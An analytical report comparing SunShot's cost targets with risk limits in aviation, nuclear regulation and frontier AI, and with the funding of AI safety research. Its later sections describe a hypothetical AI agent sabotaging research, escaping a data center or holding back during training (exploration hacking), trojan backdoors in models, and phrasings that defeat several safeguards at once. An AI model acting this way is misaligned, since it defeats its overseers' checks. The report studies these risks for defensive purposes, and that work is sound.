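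SunShot probably caused only a small part of the fall in utility-scale prices, because much of the decline came too early to be a result of the program. In 2017 dollars, the modeled cost of a fixed plant fell from $4.57 per watt in late 2009 to $3.91 in late 2010. It reached $2.66 by late 2011, only a few months after DOE announced a large round of SunShot awards, and $2.04 a year later. Almost a fifth of the total fall up to early 2017 had come by late 2010, before SunShot launched, and more than half had come by the end of the program's first year.

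Cheaper modules were the largest single cause of the fall in system costs. Feldman and colleagues attributed 50 to 75 percent of the fall between late 2009 and late 2012 to module prices, depending on the type of system. Most of the factories that brought prices down were in China and had grown partly on demand from subsidized markets such as Germany. Fu and colleagues attributed a further drop in module prices before the 2017 benchmark to a worldwide imbalance between supply and demand. In an NREL statement, Fu also cited stronger competition.

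General learning in the industry explains part of the decline in module prices. If prices had kept falling at their long-run rate of 9.5 percent a year from late 2009, they would have reached about $1.03 in early 2017, a drop 60 percent as large as the actual one. That long-run trend is itself partly the result of earlier research and subsidies, including American ones. The rapid growth of Chinese manufacturing is the most likely explanation for the other 72 cents of the decline.

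The white paper's forecast for 2016 without a new program gives another way to estimate the effect.

| Part (2010 $/W) | White paper forecast for 2016 | NREL benchmark, early 2016 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Power electronics | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| BOS | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.20 | 1.35 | 0.85 |

Module costs came in below the forecast for reasons that had little to do with DOE, so SunShot can't be credited with the whole 85 cents. Excluding modules leaves 38 cents for electronics and BOS. Even if SunShot caused all 38 cents of savings, that would account for only about 11 percent of the fall in the plant's cost between late 2009 and early 2016.

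This is probably too generous, because BOS also became cheaper as plants grew. In the 2012 model of Feldman and colleagues, a 185-megawatt plant cost 26 percent less per watt than a 5-megawatt one. Utility-scale plants finished in 2012 averaged about 16 megawatts, and by 2015 the averages were 29 megawatts for fixed plants and 37 for tracking ones. More efficient modules also required fewer racks and less labor. Developers would have had good reasons to make most of these changes without SunShot.

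However, the estimate gives SunShot no credit for modules. If Chinese manufacturers used methods that DOE-funded researchers had developed, some of SunShot's effect would show up in the price of imported modules. Prices alone aren't enough to measure this effect, but it is unlikely to have been important in 2011 and 2012, when prices fell fastest, because SunShot had only recently launched.

Home systems are a better test of the program because soft costs depended more on American rules and companies, and DOE funded several programs to reduce them. Those costs fell quickly until late 2013 and then hardly changed. This gives little reason to credit SunShot with lowering the costs that the world market could reduce least, though the programs may have kept them from rising.

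In 2017, the Department of Energy said only that the industry had cut costs "with DOE's help" and did not estimate how much of the reduction it had caused.

### Prices since 2017 and the effect of tariffs

Before adjusting for inflation, a utility-scale plant cost $1.11 per watt in early 2017 and $1.12 in early 2025. Other prices rose much more over those eight years, so the plant became about a fifth cheaper in constant dollars. NLR last updated the dataset behind the 2025 benchmark, Ramasamy's *Q1-2025 Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks*, in January 2026.

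Reported prices have also stopped falling. Projects finished in 2024 cost an average of $1.22 per watt, according to Berkeley Lab, 1 percent more than in 2023 and 73 percent less than in 2010. That was slightly short of the 75 percent reduction DOE had promised for 2020, although the price was well below $1 per watt in 2010 dollars. Almost all new plants (99 percent) now use trackers, so they produce more electricity per watt than the fixed plant DOE had in mind.

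American trade policy raises the price of a solar plant, and subsidies for American factories lower it. The U.S. Department of Energy publishes a modeled market price and a minimum sustainable price, which excludes tariffs and manufacturing subsidies to separate their effects from lasting costs. In early 2025, the minimum sustainable price for a utility-scale plant was $1.07 per watt, 5 cents below the market price.

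That 5-cent difference understates the effect of trade barriers. The benchmark plant uses modules assembled in the United States from Southeast Asian cells. Importers paid antidumping duties on these cells, meant to offset unfairly low prices, and countervailing duties, meant to offset foreign subsidies. But the module manufacturer received a federal tax credit of 7 cents per watt. If it passed the full credit on to its customers, tariffs and other market distortions added about 12 cents per watt, which the credit reduced to 5 cents.

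Stronger trade barriers could raise prices further. In one of NLR's scenarios for 2030, they raise the price of modules to 55 cents per watt, the projected cost of modules made entirely in the United States. That is 21 cents above the 2024 market price. Adding those 21 cents to the 2025 benchmark would give a plant price of $1.33 per watt, or about 92 cents in 2010 dollars. The module itself would cost about 38 cents in 2010 dollars, 12 cents below the original SunShot module target.

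## Dividing a limit on AI risk into smaller limits

DOE could divide one dollar per watt into component targets because four conditions held. Every part had a price in the same unit, and these prices added up to the price of the plant. DOE could roughly measure a starting point. The list of parts was complete because balance of system covered everything else.

Risk apportionment applies the same idea to safety. A regulator sets a maximum acceptable risk of some harm and divides it among the harm's possible causes. Aviation and nuclear regulators have done this for decades, though both leave important causes out of the calculation. Proposals for AI borrow from these fields, but their risk limits are placeholders or invented examples.

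Whether risks add up depends on how the harm comes about. If any one of several causes is enough to produce a disaster, the total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks:

P(disaster) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the list of causes is complete, a regulator who keeps the risk from each cause within its share of the limit also keeps the total within the limit. This is true even if the causes are related. Safeguards work differently, because a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Engineers can multiply the safeguards' failure rates to get the total risk only if the failures are independent.

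### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known risk limit in aviation comes from the Concorde program. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10 percent of these, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Analyzing every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

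1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

This history appears in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for airplane manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still uses the same numbers.

The starting point and the list of parts were much rougher than SunShot's. The trade magazine Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts the accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours. If systems caused 10 percent of those accidents, a limit of one per 10 million hours would have required a fourfold improvement. The figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumption that saved work. An airplane with 300 of them, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. Like DOE's proportional split, the equal split doesn't consider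 which parts are easiest to improve.

Nobody can test a rate of one in a billion directly. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of components. If two independent units each have a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is about one in a billion.

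That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Any set of failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent counts as a single failure. To find shared causes, engineers check equipment installed close together and study outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tires. They also look for mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could disable several units at once.

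The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew or maintenance errors, so specialists judge whether a crew would notice a problem and have time to respond. Some integrated systems have too many possible states to test, so manufacturers can use development assurance, a disciplined process for specifying, building and checking a system. The process is stricter where a failure would do more harm. The FAA also warns that its probabilities are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience suggests a failure can happen.

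### From a health goal to limits on reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from the risk to people living near a nuclear plant. In 1986, it decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average neighbor's risk of prompt death from other accidents. It also limited the added risk of cancer death to 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes how the agency turned these health objectives into objectives for the plant.

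| Event | Objective |
| --- | --- |
| Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Failure of the containment, if the core is damaged | 1 in 10 |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million per year |

Multiplying the objectives for core damage and containment gives the objective for a large early release. The last two rows are consistent if an average person within a mile has a 5 percent chance of dying promptly from such a release.

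The NRC divided a sequence of events, while DOE divided a list of costs. In SunShot, cheap modules could make up for expensive installation. By the same logic, a reactor with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 would meet the objective for releases even without effective containment. The NRC's advisory committee wanted separate objectives to prevent a plant from having "great core protection but marginal containment performance". Separate objectives make sense for risks because the containment would still limit the harm if the estimate of core damage were wrong by a factor of ten.

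The agency also found that a limit on one part can be stricter than the goal it serves. In 1986, it proposed that large releases should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". Its staff concluded in 1993 that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and they stopped trying to define it. Staff at the NRC (1997) later proposed an objective for the frequency of large early releases instead, counting only those that happen before people nearby can evacuate.

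The numerical objectives left out several dangers. The 1983 version of the policy excluded sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its risk. They also recognized that how well a company runs its plant matters a great deal, but they had no comparable way to quantify it. The health objectives don't cover contaminated land either. The advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10 percent of an objective. This principle is useful even when the list of causes is incomplete.

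In 1990, the NRC's commissioners let staff divide the limit on large releases into smaller objectives but considered the results of risk analysis too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. In 2000, the commissioners told staff to state in the policy that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of limit that could apply to the most capable AI models:

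- A compute threshold limits the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model.
- A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon.
- A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be.

Computation is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, and estimates of risk, which is what society cares about, are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable. Companies would then use that level, the capability threshold, for most decisions. The paper leaves the numbers in the risk threshold as placeholders: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a model to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

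*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to SunShot's method. It treats the maximum acceptable risk, or risk tolerance, as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. A developer that wants to improve its model's coding could give more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other harms. The developer would then set thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a certain capability, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. If the safeguards can't reach that strength, development has to stop until they do.

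In their example, a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. The developer must then protect the model against theft at "security level 3" to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. Campos and colleagues say the example is fictional and acknowledge that links between capabilities and risks are still hard to establish. The example also leaves out misuse by paying customers, which protection against theft doesn't prevent. The framework sets separate thresholds for safeguards on the model's use to address that risk.

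Society's limit on AI risk would have to be divided among companies before any company divided its share among capabilities. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If that limit were 1 percent a year and ten developers each treated it as their own, the total risk could reach 9.6 percent a year, assuming their risks were independent.

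Their comparison with aviation shows how easily the limit for one part can be mistaken for the limit for the whole. They give the acceptable rate as one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flight. But that figure applies to each failure condition. The British calculation allowed 100 times that rate for all systems together, or one accident per 1,142 years of flight, and 1,000 times that rate for all causes. An AI policy that used one in a billion as its total limit would be far stricter than the aviation standard.

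*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies the terminology of Campos and colleagues to companies' safety policies. It recommends that each company state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, and use risk models to explain why its safeguards keep the remaining risk below that level.

The EU AI Act requires the code of practice for general-purpose AI to cover how companies manage the most serious risks. The passage of the Act that Koessler and colleagues quote requires these measures to be proportionate and to take the severity and probability of the risks into account, but it doesn't state an acceptable probability. The Act does set a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. It presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk" and gives the model's developer more duties.

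Other researchers have tried to estimate the risk itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm that a set of attack scenarios would cause without AI. It then uses models' scores on Cybench and BountyBench, another cybersecurity test, to estimate how much AI changes each step of an attack. It combines the steps into an overall risk estimate using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) covers the general approach and draws on earlier work in probabilistic risk analysis.

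An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to divide an increase in damage among its causes. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5 percent of attacks succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to three per group and the success rate to 8 percent, expected damage rises to $240 million. More attempts alone would have added $50 million, and a higher success rate alone would have added $60 million. The remaining $30 million comes from the two changes acting together, so any rule for assigning it to one cause is partly arbitrary. DOE had a milder version of this problem when more efficient modules made racks cheaper.

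The next table shows which of these numbers are actual limits.

| Source | Number | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Guidance in use, but not sufficient alone |
| NRC | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage | Goal, not a licensing requirement |
| Koessler and colleagues | X amount of damage, Y percentage points | Placeholders |
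| Campos and colleagues | Below 1% a year for $500 million in damage | Fictional example |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Increase in expected harm from cyberattacks due to AI | Estimate, not a limit |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Law, but measures computation and not risk |

### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose a developer uses three safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users send, and filters what the model sends back. Each safeguard fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts:

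0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

But the safeguards might share a weakness. If the developer trained all three on similar examples of dangerous requests, an unusual phrasing that gets past one could get past the others. If every failure has a shared cause, all three fail together once in 100 attempts, and the two extra safeguards add no protection.

Most real cases probably lie in between. The next table shows cases where some share of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats all three, and the rest are independent. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 1,000 separate attempts succeeds.

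| Failures with a shared cause | All three fail together | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| All | 1 in 100 | Over 99% |

If even 1 percent of failures share a cause, the combined failure rate is about 100 times higher than simple multiplication gives. To keep the combined rate near one in a million, the developer would have to show that shared causes account for no more than about 1 in 10,000 failures.

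Testing the safeguards one at a time can't show that they fail independently. The developer has to test them together, and even 10,000 attempts without a joint failure would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the joint failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The same test is better at disproving independence, because it would produce about ten joint failures if 10 percent of failures had a shared cause.

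Attackers make the problem worse because they look for shared weaknesses on purpose. A bird hits the part of an airplane where two backup systems run side by side only by chance, but a person who discovers a phrasing that defeats all three safeguards can use it again and tell others. The failure rate in ordinary use may therefore be a poor predictor of the failure rate under attack. If AI developers followed the FAA's rule, they would have to count the three safeguards as one until they had shown that the three were independent.

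### How AI risk compares with the four conditions

Different harms can be measured in a common unit, but this involves value judgments. Money is a suitable unit for harm from cyberattacks, and deaths for harm from biological weapons, so a single budget needs an exchange rate between the two. Nuclear regulators have faced the same problem. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent an early death. Campos and colleagues accept that the severity of some AI harms may be too hard to quantify. For those harms, they would set a maximum probability for a described event, such as a 10 percent yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. These limits add up to a meaningful total only if the events are similarly bad.

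Measuring a starting point is harder still. Cybercrime happens often enough to provide a baseline, but there is no record of past catastrophes in which an AI system escaped human control. A short period without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk were 1 percent, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90 percent, and at 5 percent a year it would still be about 60 percent. Solar developers, by contrast, could compare DOE's estimates with what they paid for their next plant.

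The biggest obstacle may be listing every cause of risk. DOE knew the total price and calculated balance of system by subtracting the other parts, so balance of system included anything DOE had forgotten. A developer could reserve part of a risk budget for unknown causes, but it could not tell how much of the reserve it was using, because nobody has measured the total risk. New abilities can also add causes to the list. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have removed dangerous biology from a model's training data, but a user could now supply that knowledge in the request.

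These problems are smallest for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which have past cases, a natural unit and fairly well-understood steps. They are greatest for loss of control. A company with a risk budget might therefore carefully manage the risks it can measure and treat the rest as zero. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it had no way to measure the risk, but said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low.

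### Whether to set numerical limits anyway

The best reason to set a number is that companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they state how much. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. Applying the same limit to different harms would also help a company avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one, although Koessler and colleagues note that risk estimates alone could do this. A limit on risk also lets developers choose their own safeguards, much as DOE's price target did not prescribe a technology.

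Their main objection is that estimating AI risk is extremely hard. If plausible estimates of a model's risk run from 0.01 to 10 percent a year, developers can't use a limit of 1 percent to decide whether to release it. A limit would still help if the whole range were above or below it, but developers are likely to need the most guidance when a model's risk is close to the limit.

A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. SunShot had less of this problem because anyone could compare a modeled price with prices in actual sales. For AI, Campos and colleagues propose that independent experts check the methods and run their own tests, and that developers estimate the upper end of a model's capabilities. These measures would help more with estimating capabilities, which outsiders can test, than with later steps of the calculation, such as how many criminals would use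 the model, where experts have to rely much more on judgment.

The remaining objections concern values. The same capability can help a scientist develop a drug and a terrorist develop a toxin, so a limit on harm alone could block a model whose benefits are much larger than its harms. Someone also has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and both papers say regulators would have more legitimacy than companies to do so. Until regulators decide, a published number would at least let outsiders see and dispute a choice that companies now make implicitly.

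Because risk estimates are uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. The nuclear advisory committee took a similar position in 1987. It acknowledged that risk analysts could not calculate precise values but argued that regulators and companies would make more balanced and consistent decisions with safety goals than without them. This is a good argument for using numbers to compare dangers and find neglected ones, but a much weaker one for releasing a dangerous model because its estimated risk is slightly below a limit.

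The NRC also tested its goals for two years before adopting them. Starting in 1983, it compared them with earlier regulatory decisions but did not use them for licensing. The goals generally supported those decisions, though the result depended on how the staff treated uncertainty. AI companies could run a similar trial by applying a proposed limit to models they have already released. If different teams reached very different estimates for the same model, the limit would not yet be ready for use in release decisions.

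## Dividing AI safety research into parts that can be funded

DOE set a target price for a whole solar plant, derived target prices for its parts, and ran funding programs for each part. A search for an AI safety program that does the same found none. The search covered public documents from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British research funder ARIA, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. These organizations are only part of the field, so such a program could exist elsewhere.

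Some of these organizations have done part of what SunShot did. AISI has a method for dividing a safety goal into research questions, but it hasn't quantified the parts. ARIA has budgeted for separate technical areas. IARPA's TrojAI program had numerical targets and independent tests, though only for one narrow problem.

### From a safety claim to research questions

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI researchers write "sketches" of safety cases for AI systems that don't exist yet. They make up the details of the system and look for claims in the case that nobody could currently support.

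*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own research. The agent works in an isolated data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back something like a research paper. The company resets the data center before the next run. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results, in ways that humans can't recognize.

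The proposed safeguard is a training method called debate. One AI model breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. People, or a model that imitates them, judge the smallest claims. Researchers aim to design the rules so that neither debater can earn a higher reward by being dishonest.

The top claim of the safety case is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. For the agent, Buhl and colleagues divide this into two claims: the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε, and the company's setup can tolerate that many mistakes. They then divide the claim about the error rate into three, which leaves four key claims:

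1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers.
3. The agent's error rate stays below ε while the company uses it.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The paper keeps dividing each claim until it reaches something that evidence could support. The table simplifies the result and gives a research question for each claim, based on the open problems and objections the paper lists.

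| Key claim | Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Research question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | A mathematical proof | Which debate rules need the least computation? |
| 1 | Training has settled on a stable strategy | Further training brings little improvement | Does debate training reliably settle in practice? |
| 1 | The agent isn't avoiding better strategies | No known method | How can developers detect an agent that holds back? |
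| 2 | A short debate gives the same answer as an exhaustive one | A mathematical proof | Can the rules stop debaters from winning with flaws that are too hard to find? |
| 2 | Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | When do judges make predictable mistakes? |
| 2 | Small errors in the estimates don't change the answer | None yet | How often does this fail, and can debate work without it? |
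| 3 | Continued training keeps the error rate low | Evidence that the training is set up correctly | What counts as one action when the agent does research? |
| 4 | Sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can take in one run | Analysis of possible attacks | Could small errors in separate runs add up? |

Exploration hacking is a gap in the argument that could become a research project. An agent might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. It could then appear to have reached its best play while still holding back. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out, but they list several methods to try. In one, developers keep the first debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was already playing its best. A funder could pay a team to build a model that deliberately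 holds back and check whether this test detects it.

The researchers admit that singling out exploration hacking as the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch". Training could also fail for other reasons, such as the model settling on a mediocre strategy by accident, so a funder who followed the sketch would be relying on an untested technical judgment, much as DOE did when it favored thin films.

There is also little evidence so far that debate works well enough. In some experiments, it helped judges answer more accurately when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. This result has not carried over to experiments in which debaters and judges had much the same information. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques and would probably not apply to the most dangerous superhuman systems, for which even a few mistakes could be disastrous.

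The sketch still influenced AISI's plans. According to Buhl and colleagues, it became the basis for the alignment section of the institute's research agenda.

### Why the claims do not work like prices

SunShot's component targets added up to a total, so cheap modules could offset expensive installation. The four key claims about debate training don't work this way, because all of them must hold and strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. For example, if training teaches the agent to win debates perfectly but the judges reward convincing lies, the agent will have learned to lie convincingly.

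Suppose a developer is 90 percent confident in each of the four claims. If the claims are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66 percent

To reach 95 percent confidence overall, it would need almost 99 percent confidence in each claim. If it were only 20 percent confident in one claim, its confidence in the whole argument could not exceed 20 percent, however good the other evidence was.

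A cent saved on any part of a solar plant was worth the same to the buyer, but progress on a safety case is worth most where the evidence is weakest, so a funder should divide its money differently. For example, confidence levels of 95, 90, 90 and 20 percent in four claims multiply to 15 percent. Raising the 20 to 40 percent doubles the product, while raising one of the 90s to 100 percent only brings it to 17. But the weakest claim may also be the hardest to improve.

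If a safety argument fails, the developer loses one reason for believing the system is safe, though the system may still be safe. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest combining their argument with others, such as tests of the system's behavior or studies of its internal workings. Two independent arguments, each 66 percent likely to be sound, would give 88 percent confidence that at least one is sound. This is a reason to fund several approaches, provided they don't share a weakness.

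Some trade-offs are possible inside a safety case too, because better checks can make up for a less reliable agent. Suppose each run consists of 1,000 actions, one action in 1,000 is bad, and successful sabotage takes five bad actions. If bad actions occur at random, about 0.4 percent of runs would contain at least five. If better checks raised the number needed to ten, the agent could take three times as many bad actions, and only about 0.1 percent of runs would be at risk.

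But this calculation fails if the agent chooses when to take bad actions. An average of one bad action per run allows 1,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs. An agent that concentrated them, five to a run, could sabotage 200 runs, or 20 percent. The limit therefore has to hold within every run. Buhl and colleagues try to ensure this by checking every action and continuing to train the agent while the company uses it.

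*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes wider research on alignment safety cases for borrowing the term from older industries without adopting much of the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers have tended to use safety cases to justify a system after its development, when a company is about to deploy it.

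The criticism about timing applies less to AISI's debate sketch, which is for a future system and is meant to guide research. But the sketch begins with a favored technique, debate. It lists three ways the agent could cause harm (sabotaging research, smuggling out malicious code and escaping from the data center) and works through only the first. Researchers who started from the hazards might have found that data center security deserved as much money as debate.

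### What AISI and ARIA have funded

AISI also pays for alignment research by others. In July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, and supported 60 projects in eight countries. That is enough for about £450,000 per project. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to *The Alignment Project*, a listing on a government grants website.

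AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the subject into two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. Success at one could partly substitute for success at the other, because strong containment would make an untrustworthy system less dangerous. The totals do not show how much money went to each challenge, and the search found no target for either.

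The fund's future is also uncertain. In February, Capacity reported that a second round of grants would follow later in the year. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, went further in budgeting for parts of a single technical goal. Its Safeguarded AI program has £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The goal was an AI "gatekeeper" that could provide numerical safety guarantees for other AI systems in places such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA originally divided the work into three technical areas:

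- a language and platform for mathematical models of the world, safety requirements and proofs
- machine learning to help experts build those models and to train systems whose behavior they could verify
- real-world applications

DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a tender listing, puts the budget for the second phase of the machine learning area at £18 million, or 31 percent of the program's total. One team was to lead this work through 2026 and 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025).

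In late 2025, ARIA moved away from its original plan for the machine learning area and expanded the work on mathematical tools. It then reviewed how the rest of the program could serve the new objective and moved the applications toward cybersecurity, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains. By May 2026, the program had two areas, tools and applications, and ARIA attributed the change to the rapid progress of the most capable AI models. A funding call that month offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would build defenses, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would try to break them.

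The change shows how much the original parts depended on one another. The applications were meant to use the gatekeeper, so without it ARIA had to give them a new purpose. In SunShot, by contrast, savings on modules would still have lowered the price of a plant if DOE had canceled its inverter research.

The £18 million was also not the cost of closing a measured gap. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still aims for "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety", but each guarantee applies to one system and a stated set of requirements. An energy network and a hospital would need different guarantees, which could not be added up to give a total for AI safety.

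### Anthropic's public goals

Anthropic divides its safety work into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. It publishes goals for these areas in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has been a regular part of its safety policy since version 3.0 in early 2026. The latest version of the policy found is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic describes the goals as "ambitious but achievable", according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

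Anthropic's purpose resembles DOE's. Many of its goals require cooperation between departments, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes publishing them as a "forcing function" that makes this cooperation more likely. The company believes its earlier policy worked this way when it had to prepare stronger protections for more capable models. Anthropic could set the goals without first having a way to measure total risk.

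However, some of the goals describe work rather than results. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of these by launching several "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company can launch a research project on time and still learn that the idea doesn't work. Anthropic seems to have recognized this, since it replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

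DOE's target was a price, so opening a solar laboratory would not have met it. For Anthropic, an equivalent target would be a measured improvement, such as a lower rate of successful attacks against its safeguards in tests by outsiders. The search found no published budgets for the four areas, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's spending with its priorities.

### TrojAI's numerical targets

TrojAI came closest to SunShot in measurement. It addressed trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in an AI model and activates with a trigger. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose AI mistakes a stop sign with a sticky note on it for a speed limit sign. Research teams had to write software that inspected a finished model and estimated the probability that it contained a trojan.

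The Army Research Office planned a two-year program with stages of increasing difficulty. An independent group would run the software on models that the teams had never seen, starting with 100 models and later increasing to about 1,000. It would score each estimate by cross-entropy:

score = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

Lower scores are better. A detector that always answered 50 percent would score 0.693, and one that was completely certain and wrong would have an infinite score.

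To complete the first round, a team needed an average score below 0.3465, according to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the tests. This is half the score for always answering 50 percent, which is probably where the number came from. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 71 percent every time would reach it. The target therefore had a clear baseline, but it was not derived from how much protection an intelligence agency needs.

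Four teams met the target on the test models. NIST then ran their software on another hidden set of models to check whether the teams had tuned it too closely to the test.

| Team's best result | Score on the second set | Below 0.3465? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IceTorch | 0.225 | Yes |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | Yes |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | No |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | No |

Two of the four teams missed the target on the second set, and Perspecta's result was inconclusive because its margin of error was 0.117. These results are a good argument for hidden tests, since all four teams would have succeeded if judged on the first set alone.

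*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, says the metric also led teams to spend a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the large penalty for confident mistakes. This improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling infected models from clean ones. The program later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random infected model a higher score than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

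Methods that did well in one round often did not do well in another. One method that looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters scored 0.99 in the first round on malware detection but 0.72 in the third. NIST's *Results* warns that a good score on one set of models does not show that a detector works well in general. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues judged the complete removal of trojans unsolved and traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, which have too many possible triggers to search.

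The results of the rounds also could not be added up to give the total risk from trojans. Knowing that risk would require knowing how many models in use are infected, how often detectors miss them and how much harm they could do. If one model in 1,000 were infected, and a detector caught 95 percent of infected models but wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean ones, only about 2 percent of the models it flagged would be infected. TrojAI could measure error rates on its own models, but nobody knows what share of the models in use are infected.

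### Comparing the programs

The table includes SunShot for comparison. "None found" means that the search did not find a published figure.

| Program | Overall number | Component numbers | Measured baseline | Funding for each part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SunShot | $1 per watt | 50, 10 and 40 cents | 2010 prices | Programs for each part, but no fixed shares |
| AISI's debate sketch | Error limit ε, without a value | None | None | None |
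| Alignment Project | None found | None found | None found | Over £27 million in total; no division found |
| Safeguarded AI | None found | None found | None found | £18 million planned for one original area, out of £59 million |
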